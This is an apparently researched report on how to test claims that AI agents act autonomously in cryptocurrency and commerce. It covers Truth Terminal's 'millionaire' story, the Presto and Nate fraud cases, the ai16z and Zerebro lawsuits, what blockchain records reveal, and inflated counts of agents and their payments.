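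Ayrey described to Agnew a process that involves more human choice than either of these. A completion is the text a model adds to the text it is given. When a person works in branches, the model generates several completions, the person picks one, and the model continues from there. If it generated four completions at each of three points in a post, the person would be choosing among 64 possible versions and contributing up to 6 bits, twice as much as the operator in the earlier example who picked one of eight finished drafts. It is unknown how many branches Ayrey saw, or for what share of the posts.

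Ayrey's practice may have changed. The account could have posted by itself under supervision during the summer, then come under closer selection once hundreds of millions of dollars depended on its posts. He may also have selected branches from the start, with reporters hearing about different parts of the same routine. The dated statements don't settle which happened, but he had a stronger financial motive for some than for others. He declared that the model wrote its own tweets while GOAT's price was collapsing over doubts that it did, and he disclosed at the same time that he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000. He added that he had made no trades and would sell nothing until he had published a plan for the project, which weakens the motive but doesn't remove it. His admission that he selected branches did nothing to support the price, so it deserves more weight. The finding for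 selection is therefore "both" for at least some posts, with the rate unknown.

The published posts also would not reveal how incoming messages were selected. According to Blockworks, hundreds of people had been promoting their tokens to the account for months, and someone or something determined which of those messages reached the model and which got an answer. Blockworks' writer guessed that Ayrey had also nudged the model towards Andreessen, but offered no evidence except that Andreessen was an odd choice. Ettinger says the account could reply to people and worked under Ayrey's supervision, but does not say whether he approved each reply.

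**Execution.** Ayrey held the log-ins for X and controlled the money. He confirmed in July that he had created the bitcoin wallet. In October he said that he managed the account's wallet and would not change its holdings until a transparent system of governance was in place, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. Coinlive's *Truth Terminal* reports instead that the model became convinced it had a bitcoin wallet, and that Ayrey later gave it one and access to it. The model probably did not have that access or manage the money before mid-October, when, as Ettinger reported, Ayrey was still planning to let it see its balance.

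The website for GOAT is a smaller case of the same kind. Ayrey said that the bot had created the site and co-registered its address. Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* disputed both claims. The registration went through GoDaddy, a company that sells web addresses, and depended on Ayrey's two-factor authentication, a second check at log-in. A person then had to fix a fault in the address settings, and before anyone did, a hacker reportedly took over the site and used it to rob visitors. Protos was mocking the project, but nobody disputes that Ayrey's log-in was needed. The model may have chosen the address or written the pages, but it could not have completed the registration without him.

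**Funding.** Andreessen and the holders of GOAT supplied the money in the wallets. Who paid for the computing is unknown. Andreessen's grant could have covered it, though he described the recipient in different ways. On 15 October, while distancing himself from GOAT, he called the money an unconditional research grant to the account "and its creator". A week later, the page for Horowitz and Andreessen's (2024) podcast episode *Truth Terminal* described "an autonomous chatbot" and said he had granted the money to "it". Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argued he had known all along that he was paying a person, and that both men were playing up a good story. Helm, a reporter for The Information, also saw the gift as an apparent attempt to fund Ayrey's project.

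**Power to change or stop.** Protos noted that Ayrey could modify the code or shut the bot down at any time, and none of the statements above contradicts this. The foundation has since taken over the wallets and intellectual property, so more people now share that power.

### Testing the claim of an AI millionaire

The headline runs together five things that different people and programs did.

The model wrote the posts, with Ayrey selecting at least some of them.

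An anonymous user of pump.fun, a site where anyone can issue a token in minutes, created GOAT. Ayrey denied any part in launching it and said that Truth Terminal "didn't actually make it" either. The account supplied the name 66 minutes before the token appeared in the account's mentions. The podcast page suggests that Andreessen's grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, which eventually led to GOAT. But the reconstruction found only one post about such plans in the three months after the grant, and it concerned a different token, to be called TRUTH.

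Traders sent the tokens to the wallet. Blockworks reported that everything Ayrey and Truth Terminal held had been a gift, and Ettinger quoted a sceptic who said the money was not trading profit from the original $50,000. Some senders were thanking the account for its endorsement. Someone who sent an unknown coin could also hope that the account would mention it and the price would rise.

Buyers drove up the price, and there is decent evidence that the account's posts helped persuade them. When the account briefly endorsed another token, Russell, on 21 October, the token's price rose by 30% within hours, according to the reconstruction. The effect of the GOAT endorsement is hard to separate from that of the viral post of 15 October, which people wrote and other people misread. The typo also suggests that buyers were paying for the autonomy itself, since one misspelled word wiped more than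 $150 million off GOAT's market value.

Ayrey controlled the funds, and later the foundation did, but the press kept attributing trades to the bot. In January 2025, CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* presented the sale of another memecoin, Fartcoin, as the bot's act. ChainCatcher's headline, *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, was similar, but its report describes a financial committee and Ayrey discussing how to manage the assets without disturbing the market.

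Whether Truth Terminal's wallet was worth a million dollars depended on the date. In mid-October Ettinger valued it at just under $500,000, and DL News wrote that the AI "isn't a millionaire". Later that month, when all GOAT coins together were worth about $450 million, Blockworks estimated that Ayrey's own wallet and Truth Terminal's together held about 0.3% of them, or $1.35 million. Subtracting Ayrey's 1.25 million coins leaves roughly $800,000 for the agent's wallet, plus the value of its other memecoins. When GOAT's total value reached $800 million, the agent's GOAT would have been worth about $1.4 million on paper, at the price of the latest trade. Selling a large holding quickly would have pushed the price down, and Ayrey had promised not to sell.

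Truth Terminal was a "millionaire" on some days, in the sense that a wallet bearing its name held that much. The agent did not make or control the money autonomously at any point for which there is evidence, because people created the token, gave it away, bid up its price and held the keys. Pirate Wires' *The First AI Meme God* (2025) leaves it unclear whose fortune it was. Its writer was "pretty sure Andy became a millionaire" and added that, at any rate, the AI did.

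The simpler version has nonetheless persisted and reached the research literature. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) cites the case as the most famous example of an agent using cryptocurrency, and says that the agent received a wallet containing GOAT and raised its value to over $1 million by promoting it. The agent did promote the coin, but this summary omits the traders who sent the coins, the operator who asked for the endorsement, and the fact that the agent could not spend any of them. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice", but within about a week the outlet corrected itself, telling readers that "AI agent memecoin" was only half true.

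### Why Ayrey kept a person in the process

Ayrey never presented his supervision as a secret, and he gave several reasons for it. The plainest was the risk that the account would post something racist. That risk would justify watching the account and deleting things, but not choosing between branches, which he told Agnew he did in search of novelty. Choosing for novelty does more than preventing harm to mislead anyone who reads the feed as a sample of what the model produces.

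He also thought the model was too immature to be left alone. He told Agnew that it "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler", and he was uneasy that people were making a lot of money from the output of what was basically a baby. In the same interview he doubted that "agent" was the right word for it. He suggested that the agent might be the model or the ideas in it, which had persuaded other people to create tokens and him to act on its behalf.

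Ayrey's reasons for how he handled the money were mostly about fairness. He said that he knew too much about how the system worked to trade against people who didn't, and that misunderstandings about language models could move the price drastically. According to a statement carried by Coinlive, the foundation was meant to protect Truth Terminal from interference while it still "needs human help". Ayrey called this arrangement a short-term "guardianship" and said the final aim was for Truth Terminal to be a sovereign entity, subject only to its own expectations.

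It is unclear how the foundation's plans lead there. According to CoinGape, Ayrey had assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to serve as the model's agents, advocates and training data. A model trained on the council members' words would take on some of their expectations, even if they later handed over every key.

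## Using court files and regulators' cases on false claims of autonomy

Andy Ayrey chose what to disclose about how Truth Terminal worked, so his account has gaps that only he could fill. Courts and regulators can make a company hand over its messages, logs and bank records. But most legal papers appear before that happens and give one side's untested version of events. A complaint can be worded as confidently as a final judgment, so it helps to know which kind of document one is reading.

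| Document | Who writes it | Who has tested its facts by then | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil complaint | Lawyers for the person suing | Nobody | Depends on the evidence it cites |
| Indictment | Prosecutors, with the consent of a grand jury (a panel of citizens) | The grand jury, which hears only the prosecutors' side | Usually more than a complaint, but one-sided |
| Private settlement | The two sides | Nobody | None on the facts |
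| Admission | Someone with a stake in the case | Nobody, though the speaker usually knows the facts | High if it harms the speaker, low if it mainly blames someone else |
| Agreed order | A regulator, with the company's consent | The regulator's investigators | High on specific facts |
| Judgment after a trial | A judge or jury | Both sides, who can question each other's witnesses | Highest, on the questions the court had to answer |

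### How Presto reached 95%

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold a system called Presto Voice that took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, investigated these claims and published its findings as *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

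The first version of Presto's own software turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, who entered every order into the restaurant's system. The customer heard a spoken confirmation. From June 2023, Presto tested a more advanced version that could finish some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders.

The 95% figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If the system handled 1,000 orders, with a worker abroad entering all of them and restaurant staff stepping in on 40, the company could report 96% non-intervention even though a person intervened in every order. Anyone reporting an intervention rate therefore needs to specify whose interventions it includes.

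Investigators also obtained messages that outsiders would not normally see. In October 2022 a senior executive warned colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023 another executive objected that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work". These messages are good evidence because the executives were writing to each other while the company was still publishing the flattering figure.

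Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, which are not binding on anyone else. But it had already conceded the main numbers in its own filings, after it learned of the investigation. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. Four weeks later it said this figure applied only to the few restaurants with the advanced version, and that most of the others needed a human agent for every order. Presto was trying to attract investors, so it had no reason to exaggerate how much it relied on human agents.

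The SEC's findings don't cover everything Presto sold. Until September 2022, all of Presto's installed units ran on another company's software, and some of them stayed in use afterwards. Presto's executives knew that people supported that software "to some extent", but the SEC gave no rate of human involvement for it. The SEC didn't need to measure every unit's autonomy to decide whether Presto had misled investors.

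### The charges against Nate's founder

Nate's product was closer to the shopping agents of late 2026. Nate said its app would complete a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap, including choosing the size and filling in the billing and delivery details. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app needed people only for "edge cases", when its automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly made the purchases by hand.

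The SEC (2025), which sued Saniger separately, alleges that he told one investor the automation rate was above 90%. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, summarising both cases, also mentions a claimed "success" rate of 93% to 97%. If the prosecutors are right about the call centre, the automation claim is false, but the success claim could still be true because a success rate doesn't measure how much human help the app had.

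Prosecutors also describe an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees the data was a trade secret. The dashboard's records would be better evidence than any witness's estimate, because the company compiled them for its own use before anyone was charged, but the public has only the prosecutors' summary of them.

Even on the prosecutors' account, the automation rate may not have been zero for the whole period. They say that in autumn 2021 Saniger had engineers build bots, which then made some purchases alongside the contractors. Those purchases were automated, though not by the AI he had described to investors.

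The Information reported that Nate used human labour in 2022, before the SEC and prosecutors brought their cases (Fortune, 2025). Those cases have moved slowly. As of July 2025, the SEC had still not served its complaint on Saniger, apparently because he lives in Spain (Holland & Knight, 2025). He pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges that December (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025), so prosecutors will have to prove the automation rate at trial.

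In May 2026 the SEC (2026) brought a case about trading agents, which neither Presto nor Nate sold. It sued Nathan Fuller, a Texan, alleging that he raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by promising that his own AI bots would trade cryptocurrency. This allegation is also untested.

### ai16z and its future manager

The promoters of ai16z gave conflicting accounts of how autonomous its AI manager was. On Daos.fun, where they raised the fund's money, they described the fund as "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen", their name for the agent. In a launch statement on 24 October 2024, signed in the agent's name, ai16z (2024) promised "a high degree of autonomy" at first, increasing gradually to full autonomy.

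The project's notes on two public audio discussions that week are more specific. According to ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), the developers were still working on the agent's ability to swap tokens, and the agent would trade by itself "in the near future". According to ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), two days later, the agents were on test servers and developers' machines. Live trading was listed as the last of three phases, after infrastructure tests and practice with pretend money.

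These notes are strong evidence that people carried out any trades the fund made in its first days. The project published them while people were buying its token because of the AI manager, so it had no reason to understate what the agent could do. The project also wrote in the notes that the agent posted by itself every few hours and that people stepped in only to fix occasional problems. That claim helped to sell the token, so it needs support from logs.

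Reporters disagreed about who was in control. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z* (2024) described the bot as "in charge" of the fund, but also quoted a project FAQ that described autonomous trading as still to come. Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported on 30 October that people ran the fund and that a person controlled its private keys. The project's notes support Protos' account of the trading, but Protos gave no source for its statement about the keys. It also reported that the fund's assets had peaked at around $96 million, which was actually the market value of the fund's tokens. The Block put the assets at about $1 million, mostly in another token by the same developer, Shaw Walters.

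In April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, an investor living in Spain, sued Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. He proposed to represent everyone who had bought the token since its launch. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), he alleges that the defendants advertised a fund governed by an independent agent, while Walters and other insiders controlled it.

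Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, a longer summary of the lawsuit, cites only the Protos article to support that allegation, so counting the article and the lawsuit as two sources would count the same reporting twice. The article also describes the fund's first week, while the lawsuit covers 18 months, and the agent could have started trading later in that period. Much of the rest of the lawsuit concerns the borrowed name, alleged insider selling and a token exchange that allegedly diluted holders by 40%. Those claims could all be true even if an AI really managed the fund.

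In August Walters announced a settlement that handed over the project's remaining treasury. He called the claim "ridiculous" and said the project couldn't afford to fight it. The settlement is not evidence that the lawsuit was right, because a defendant without money might settle even a weak case, and the amount depended on what was left. Walters's reply is also weak evidence, because the words The Block quoted don't specify which allegation he found ridiculous. No judge or jury decided whether the agent ever managed the fund. Examining the evidence would have to start with the complaint and its exhibits, under case number 1:26-cv-3238 (Blockport, *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud*).

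### What the Zerebro complaint can support

Burwick Law, the law firm behind that lawsuit, had sued Zerebro's founders, Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes, two months earlier. Its client Jonathan Beckwith, a Canadian who bought the Zerebro token, alleges that they promoted three products that never worked: the autonomous agent, a developers' toolkit called ZerePy and a site for launching other agents. He also alleges that they secretly traded against their buyers.

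Burwick's *Complaint for Damages* (2026) presents all this as fact for 65 pages, but according to a footnote on the first page of the argument, the allegations rest on "information and belief", except for those about Beckwith's own actions and experiences. This means the lawyers have reasons to think the allegations are true but no first-hand knowledge of them. The grounds they list are public statements, press reports, blockchain records and other information from their investigation. They don't mention logs from the agent or a witness from inside the project.

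In the ten paragraphs on the missing product, the lawyers allege that the agent had no independent control over wallets, social media accounts or blockchain transactions, and that its activity "required human configuration, scripting, and manual oversight". They cite no document for either statement, which is a serious weakness. Elsewhere they argue that buyers could not have checked the founders' claims because only the founders had access to the model and the internal tools, which presumably means that the lawyers had no access either.

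The allegation is also too vague for the record sheet. Every agent needs human configuration, so proving that people configured Zerebro would not show who wrote or selected its posts. "Manual oversight" could mean that someone approved each post or looked at the account once a day. If the agent's activity needed people, some kind of agent was running, which is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that no technology existed.

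The lawyers contend that ZerePy's public code consisted of little more than placeholders, with no installer and no usable interface for developers. Their own exhibits include Yu's announcement of the release, which links to the code, and a chart of many changes to it in late 2024 and early 2025. The chart doesn't show whether those changes were substantial. A programmer could test the lawyers' claim by trying to build an agent with the version from that period. Even if the toolkit worked, that would not prove that Zerebro had posted without help.

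The section on wallets is much stronger because it cites transactions that anyone can look up. On 25 October 2024, one wallet created a billion tokens and bought about 15% of them in the same transaction. It later sent 70 million tokens to a second wallet. On 25 November, the second wallet sent 230,000 of those through a chain of other wallets, and the last one in the chain sent 22,991 to each of ten wallets. According to *Complaint for Damages*, all ten then traded rapidly, made about $200,000 each and sent the proceeds to one address.

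Ten strangers would be very unlikely to receive the same odd number of tokens at the same moment and then behave alike, so the pattern supports the claim of common control. It doesn't identify the controller. For that, the lawyers need evidence from outside the blockchain, and they offer several kinds:

- Cortes publicly identified one wallet as the development team's, and tokens worth about $450,000 moved into it from the network in April 2025.
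- Wallets from the network reappear in transactions for later projects that the lawyers link to Yu and Cortes.
- Some of the money, including about $2 million at Coinbase and $2.2 million at Kraken, ended up in accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges.

The exchange accounts could provide the best evidence, because exchanges usually check their customers' identities and a court can order them to disclose the names. The lawyers' label for the address that collected the proceeds, "Agustin Offboarding Wallet 3", is much weaker evidence. Blockchain addresses don't come with names, and the lawyers don't explain who chose this name. If their own analysts chose it, it adds no evidence about who controlled the address.

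The lawyers trace more than $12 million to exchanges and other exit routes, and estimate that the founders took about $50 million. The larger figure depends on small transfers and on wallets that the lawyers could only partly see, so the two totals need to be kept separate.

Even if a court accepted the whole wallet analysis, that would not establish whether the agent was autonomous. The analysis concerns who traded the token, and nobody claims that the Zerebro agent chose those trades. The ten wallets' matching behaviour suggests that a program controlled them, probably by following rules somebody had set. Founders who secretly manipulated a token's price could still have run an agent that wrote its own posts, although their claim that it did so would be less credible.

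The founders' own statements are hard to use as evidence. According to the complaint, Yu attributed some wallets to outside hackers and publicly offered to testify that Cortes had used certain wallets. Blaming a co-founder is not an admission, because it shifts liability to someone else. Yu conceded more when he published addresses he called Zerebro company wallets, because that connects the business he co-founded to specific transactions.

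Insiders' testimony at trial raises the same difficulty. Law360's *Crypto Co. Founder's Atty Tells Jury Biz Partner Lied, Not Him* reports on a California case in which prosecutors accused a founder of falsely claiming that his firm's automatic trading platform was running. His lawyer called the government's cooperating witness "a stone cold liar". Cooperating witnesses often hope for lenient treatment, so their testimony is safest to rely on when messages or logs from the time support it.

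One episode in the complaint involves a false claim about what triggered a token launch. In May 2025 Yu allegedly staged his own death, and a new token appeared, supposedly launched by a "deadman's switch" because he was no longer there to stop it. The press later reported that he was alive, so his death cannot have triggered the launch, although a timer may have.

ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death* reported the lawsuit's filing in February 2026 without a response from either founder. It is unclear whether they have since answered it in court. The agent's autonomy belongs under "unknown" on the record sheet until there is a defence to compare with the complaint. There is good support, however, for common control of the trading wallets.

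### Developers said to have impersonated their agents

The simplest kind of false claim to autonomy is a developer typing messages under an agent's name. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) state as fact that developers have done this for financial gain, and add that others allegedly manipulated agents' outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments. They cite three posts on X from 2024 for these incidents, which is weaker support than their wording suggests.

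Grigor and colleagues cite a post by Joyce and Slipstream about an agent called raiba ai, which they describe as evidence, in the agent's logging system, that a developer impersonated the AI. To confirm this lead, an investigator would need the log itself, some assurance that nobody had altered it, and the developer's reply. The log would also have to show which messages the developer passed off as the agent's and which were ordinary tests.

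The other two references do not establish that an incident happened. Grigor and colleagues describe one, by Miya Hedge, as a discussion of "manipulation risks", including bias by an agent's owner, rather than of an actual event. The other is about Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal. The account had posted a request for a stipend for Ayrey, its operator, which may be the salary that Grigor and colleagues meant. Ayrey stood to benefit, so he had a motive to write the request himself, but the request alone doesn't show that he did.

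## Reading blockchain records: what they show and what they cannot

Blockchain records provided the best evidence in the Zerebro complaint. They are also a way to test some claims about an agent's autonomy, but what they can show depends on what a transaction contains.

### What one payment leaves on the ledger

Suppose the agent that buys a picture for 5 USDC pays on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase developed. USDC exists there as a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain. This contract keeps the list of who owns how many units. When the agent pays, the contract updates the list, and anyone can then read the following:

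| Item | In this payment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent's wallet address | Who has the key |
| Contract and function called | The USDC contract, "transfer" | Why the transfer happened |
| Recipient | Another address | Whether it belongs to an illustrator |
| Amount | 5 USDC | Whether anyone delivered a picture |
| Time | When the network added the payment | When someone or something decided to pay |
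| Signature | Valid for the sender's key | Who or what decided to sign |

Some blockchain records need decoding to show what a transaction did. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 87,359 transactions from wallets linked to registered agents. Some trades went through intermediary contracts, so the function called at the top level did not show that they were trades.

The sender listed for a transaction is also not always the payer. In x402, a payment system for software that buys from websites, the buyer signs an authorisation. A company called a facilitator then submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee, so the ledger lists the facilitator as the sender. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, therefore identified payers from the signed authorisations. They found 491,587 paying wallets on Base, whereas counting senders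 would have given 129.

A valid signature proves that someone or something used the key on that transaction, and that nobody changed the amount or the recipient afterwards. It doesn't show who or what decided to pay, because the wallet software calculates the signature from the private key and the content of the transaction, neither of which includes that decision. On Solana, another blockchain popular with agent projects, the same key and the same transaction always produce the same signature.

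At least three processes could have produced the payment for the picture:

- The model chose the picture, and the program signed without asking anyone.
- The model suggested the picture, and the operator pressed "confirm" in a wallet app.
- A script with no language model in it pays that address 5 USDC every Monday.

Only the first would meet *SoK*'s definition of an autonomous financial agent, but all three leave the same entry on the blockchain. The evidence that distinguishes them is elsewhere, in the log of model calls, the wallet app's approval history or the script's code.

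A longer payment history helps only a little. Fifty payments of exactly 5 USDC, each on a Monday morning, could come from a script or from a model that runs once a week with an instruction to buy one picture. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) grouped trading bots by their on-chain behaviour and found that researchers could infer a bot's intent only indirectly.

### Ten investment agents out of 1,900 projects

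Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, ran into this problem when they examined agents that claim to invest. They started with about 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that CoinGecko, a token price tracker, had tagged as AI, and added venture-funded companies from a second database. They kept the 1,035 projects that used decentralised finance (trading, lending and similar services that run on smart contracts), existed mainly for investment and presented themselves as using AI. They then picked ten that were open to the public, favouring large projects but keeping a mix of strategies.

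| What the project does | Projects | With public wallet addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Trades with pooled money | Alpha Arena, Axelrod, Eliza (formerly ai16z) | All three |
| Follows passive strategies, such as moving deposits to earn interest | Axal, Giza | None |
| Gives advice or simulates trades | AIXBT, Numerai, Surf, TrueNorth, Truth Terminal | AIXBT |

Yu and colleagues could follow the transactions of the four projects with public addresses, but could not verify whether the agent had executed them or a person had signed them. Outsiders could check even less about the other six projects.

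In the abstract, Yu and colleagues accurately report that many of the projects "do not yet provide clear evidence" of autonomous trading. In the conclusion, they go further and write that "most agents do not autonomously execute trades". Ten hand-picked projects can't support a claim about most agents, and Yu and colleagues say the sample is not statistically representative. Failing to verify that an agent traded alone also doesn't show that a person traded for it.

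Seven of the ten don't trade pooled money, but that doesn't show how autonomous they are. TrueNorth needs the user's approval for each trade. Giza moves customers' deposits automatically once they have paid in, according to *Will Agents take over DeFi?* (2026), an article from the cryptocurrency trading firm DWF Labs. Giza may well be more autonomous at its narrower job than some of the agents that do trade pooled money.

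### How ElizaOS and Virtuals agents work

Yu and colleagues also studied the two systems behind many of these agents. One of them, ElizaOS, grew out of ai16z, the fund whose management by AI was later disputed in a lawsuit. When a message reaches an ElizaOS agent, components called providers add context, such as prices and the wallet's balance. The model then chooses from a list of actions, such as swapping one token for another. Afterwards, components called evaluators update the agent's memory.

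ElizaOS's core software can't trade. A developer has to add that ability with a plugin from a registry of more than 90. ElizaOS's code is public, but the choice of plugins for a particular agent is not, so readers can't tell from the phrase "runs on ElizaOS" whether an agent can make payments.

Virtuals Protocol is a platform on Base for launching agents together with their tokens. In its decision software, GAME, a planner chooses among specialised workers, each of which carries out a series of functions that may include transactions. Here too, developers choose the plugins. Virtuals issues each agent as an NFT, a one-of-a-kind token, with its own wallet address. Under the technical standard Virtuals uses, whoever owns the NFT normally controls the wallet, so an investigator should find out who the owner is before accepting that the agent has "its own" wallet.

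Virtuals agents can also hire one another, with the payment held in escrow during the job. According to Dune, a blockchain data company, they sign messages on the blockchain at the request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation stages. These messages help trace a payment to the request behind it, which a transfer alone doesn't allow. But a person with an agent's key could sign any of its messages.

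The ElizaOS team told Yu and colleagues that large language models (LLMs) "cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that most agents on its platform were basic connections to other services, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". Both teams benefit when people think their agents are capable, so these modest remarks are more credible than their marketing. However, they are only two teams' impressions and aren't backed by a count of agents. The ElizaOS remark is also about skill rather than autonomy, since an agent can trade badly without any human involvement.

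Yu and colleagues selected agents from the period up to November 2025. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that language models have since traded on a much larger scale. The researchers work for the laboratory that ran DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading contest in February and March 2026. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, wrote strategies and set five sliders for settings such as risk and trade size. A language model then chose the trades.

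The laboratory's logs record 7.5 million model calls and about 300,000 on-chain actions, or about one action for every 25 calls. The other calls, including every decision to wait, left nothing on the blockchain. The public record can also make accounts look more coordinated than they were. On 1 March, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within an hour, which an outsider could easily have taken for one trader with many wallets. Users had funded and configured these accounts, but the accounts all ran the same model in the same software.

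### What the token holders' losses measure

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu and colleagues analysed 11 treasury wallets on Solana, seven belonging to ElizaOS agents and the others to Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO. They also calculated profits and losses for 925,323 wallets that had held the related agent tokens. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries had gained $34.3 million, mostly on paper, while the token holders had together lost $191.7 million. About 62% of the holders' wallets had lost money, and the top 1% of the profitable wallets had taken 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion.

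Aiccelerate DAO accounts for most of the $191.7 million net loss, although it had only about 1% of the wallets. Its share is about $166 million, calculated by multiplying its average result by its number of wallets. One of those wallets lost $56.7 million. Holders of the ai16z token, the largest project, were down about $4.5 million in total, while holders of the tokens linked to Truth Terminal and Zerebro were ahead overall. For every token, however, the median holder's result was zero or negative.

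The calculation can also record a loss on tokens that were never bought. Yu and colleagues worked from daily balances and could not distinguish purchases from gifts, so they treated every increase as a purchase at that day's price. If a wallet receives 1,000 free tokens at $1 each and the price falls to ten cents, this method records a $900 loss. Truth Terminal's holdings came largely from gifts, so the negative result for its treasury may reflect falling prices rather than bad trades.

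There are other reasons to read the paper with some caution. It gives the holders' combined peak gain as $2.4 billion in some places and $3.85 billion in another, without explaining the difference. It lists Truth Terminal among the projects without public addresses, yet includes its treasury in an analysis that required a public address. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, which develops a blockchain. Both companies have an interest in the paper's hopeful reading of the losses as signs of an immature market, though not in the losses themselves.

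These sums don't show who or what made the trades. They also don't show how well the agents traded, because the holders' results depended on the price of the agent token. Axelrod, one of the three projects that trade pooled money, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak, but its treasury never held more than $2,244. Investing that money had almost no effect on what the holders gained or lost.

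### Estimates of how much activity comes from agents

Promoters and journalists sometimes state what share of all blockchain activity comes from AI agents. A well-known figure is 19%, which comes from the April 2026 article that describes Giza and is credited to DWF Ventures, the investment arm of DWF Labs. The article's opening summary attributes an estimated 19% of all on-chain activity to "agentic activity", but the main text attributes it to "automated and agentic activity", which would include every fixed script.

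DWF Labs doesn't define an agent, explain how agents were counted or name the reports it relies on. It also doesn't say whether the 19% refers to transactions, money or users. The article's next sentence attributes 76% of transfer volume in stablecoins, such as USDC, to bots. Both numbers can be right only if they measure different things. DWF Labs also writes that most agents still work as analysts or co-pilots, which would leave a person to approve many of the transactions.

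Two other estimates of 19% were already circulating. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI crypto apps see explosive user growth in 2025* reported that AI-powered apps had 19% of the market for blockchain apps, but that figure is about software that people use. An article carried by the exchange MEXC mentions headlines claiming that x402 accounted for 19% of all transactions on Base, a figure that an analyst at the data company Artemis disputed. DWF Labs' article does not show whether its number came from either of these.

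Counts of registered agents are easier to trace but no more informative. BNB Chain (2026) announced in April that the number of agents on blockchains had grown from 337 in January to more than 150,000, and that it hosted more of them than any other network. The announcement concerned ERC-8004, a public register in which anyone can create an identity for an agent. By August, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities, 62% of them on BNB Chain's main network. Agents there had received one feedback record for every 20 agents, compared with ten records per agent on Base.

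*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classed 49.5% of registrations as empty and another 47.0% as filled in from a template and then left inactive. It classed only 0.9% as genuine, meaning they had fuller descriptions and few signs of mass registration. Meeting those criteria still doesn't show that a language model runs the agent.

Better detection methods have so far not distinguished language-model agents from simple scripts. In *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024) trained software on 133 addresses used by people and 137 used by bots. This approach can separate people from bots, but it puts both kinds of bot in the same class. Separating the two kinds would require addresses known to belong to language-model agents, which an operator's records, such as those from DX Terminal Pro, might supply.

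Websites offer much richer evidence than blockchains because a shop can record every step that leads to a purchase, while the blockchain records only the payment. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) recorded what AI agents did on web pages and used those traces to identify which of 14 models was in control, scoring up to 96% on a measure that penalises both misses and false matches.

### Artificial volume in agent payments

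x402 should be the easiest place to count agents, because its designers built it for them. A program requests something from a website, gets back a price, and sends the request again with a signed payment. Nothing in the system requires the program to use AI, however, and many of the payments are not purchases in any ordinary sense.

Estimates of agent payments over the same 30 days in February and March 2026 differ by a factor of 15. Levine writes in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* that Bloomberg reported $24 million, using data from x402's own website. Levine found about $3 million on the blockchain. Artemis's filter for wash trading, in which the same owner is on both sides of a transaction, reduced this to $1.6 million. Levine invests in cryptocurrency companies for a living, so he had little reason to make the market look small. But according to Four Pillars, Artemis keeps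 the filter's rules secret so that projects can't evade them, which means outsiders can't check the filter.

Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026, and published the rules they used to classify them. They called a payment fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if the money never left a closed group of wallets. They called a payment internal if the payer and recipient belonged to the same group, linked mainly by a shared source of funds, but some money left the group.

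| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| To someone outside any known group | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Three wallets produced most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them. This cost the group about $6,900.

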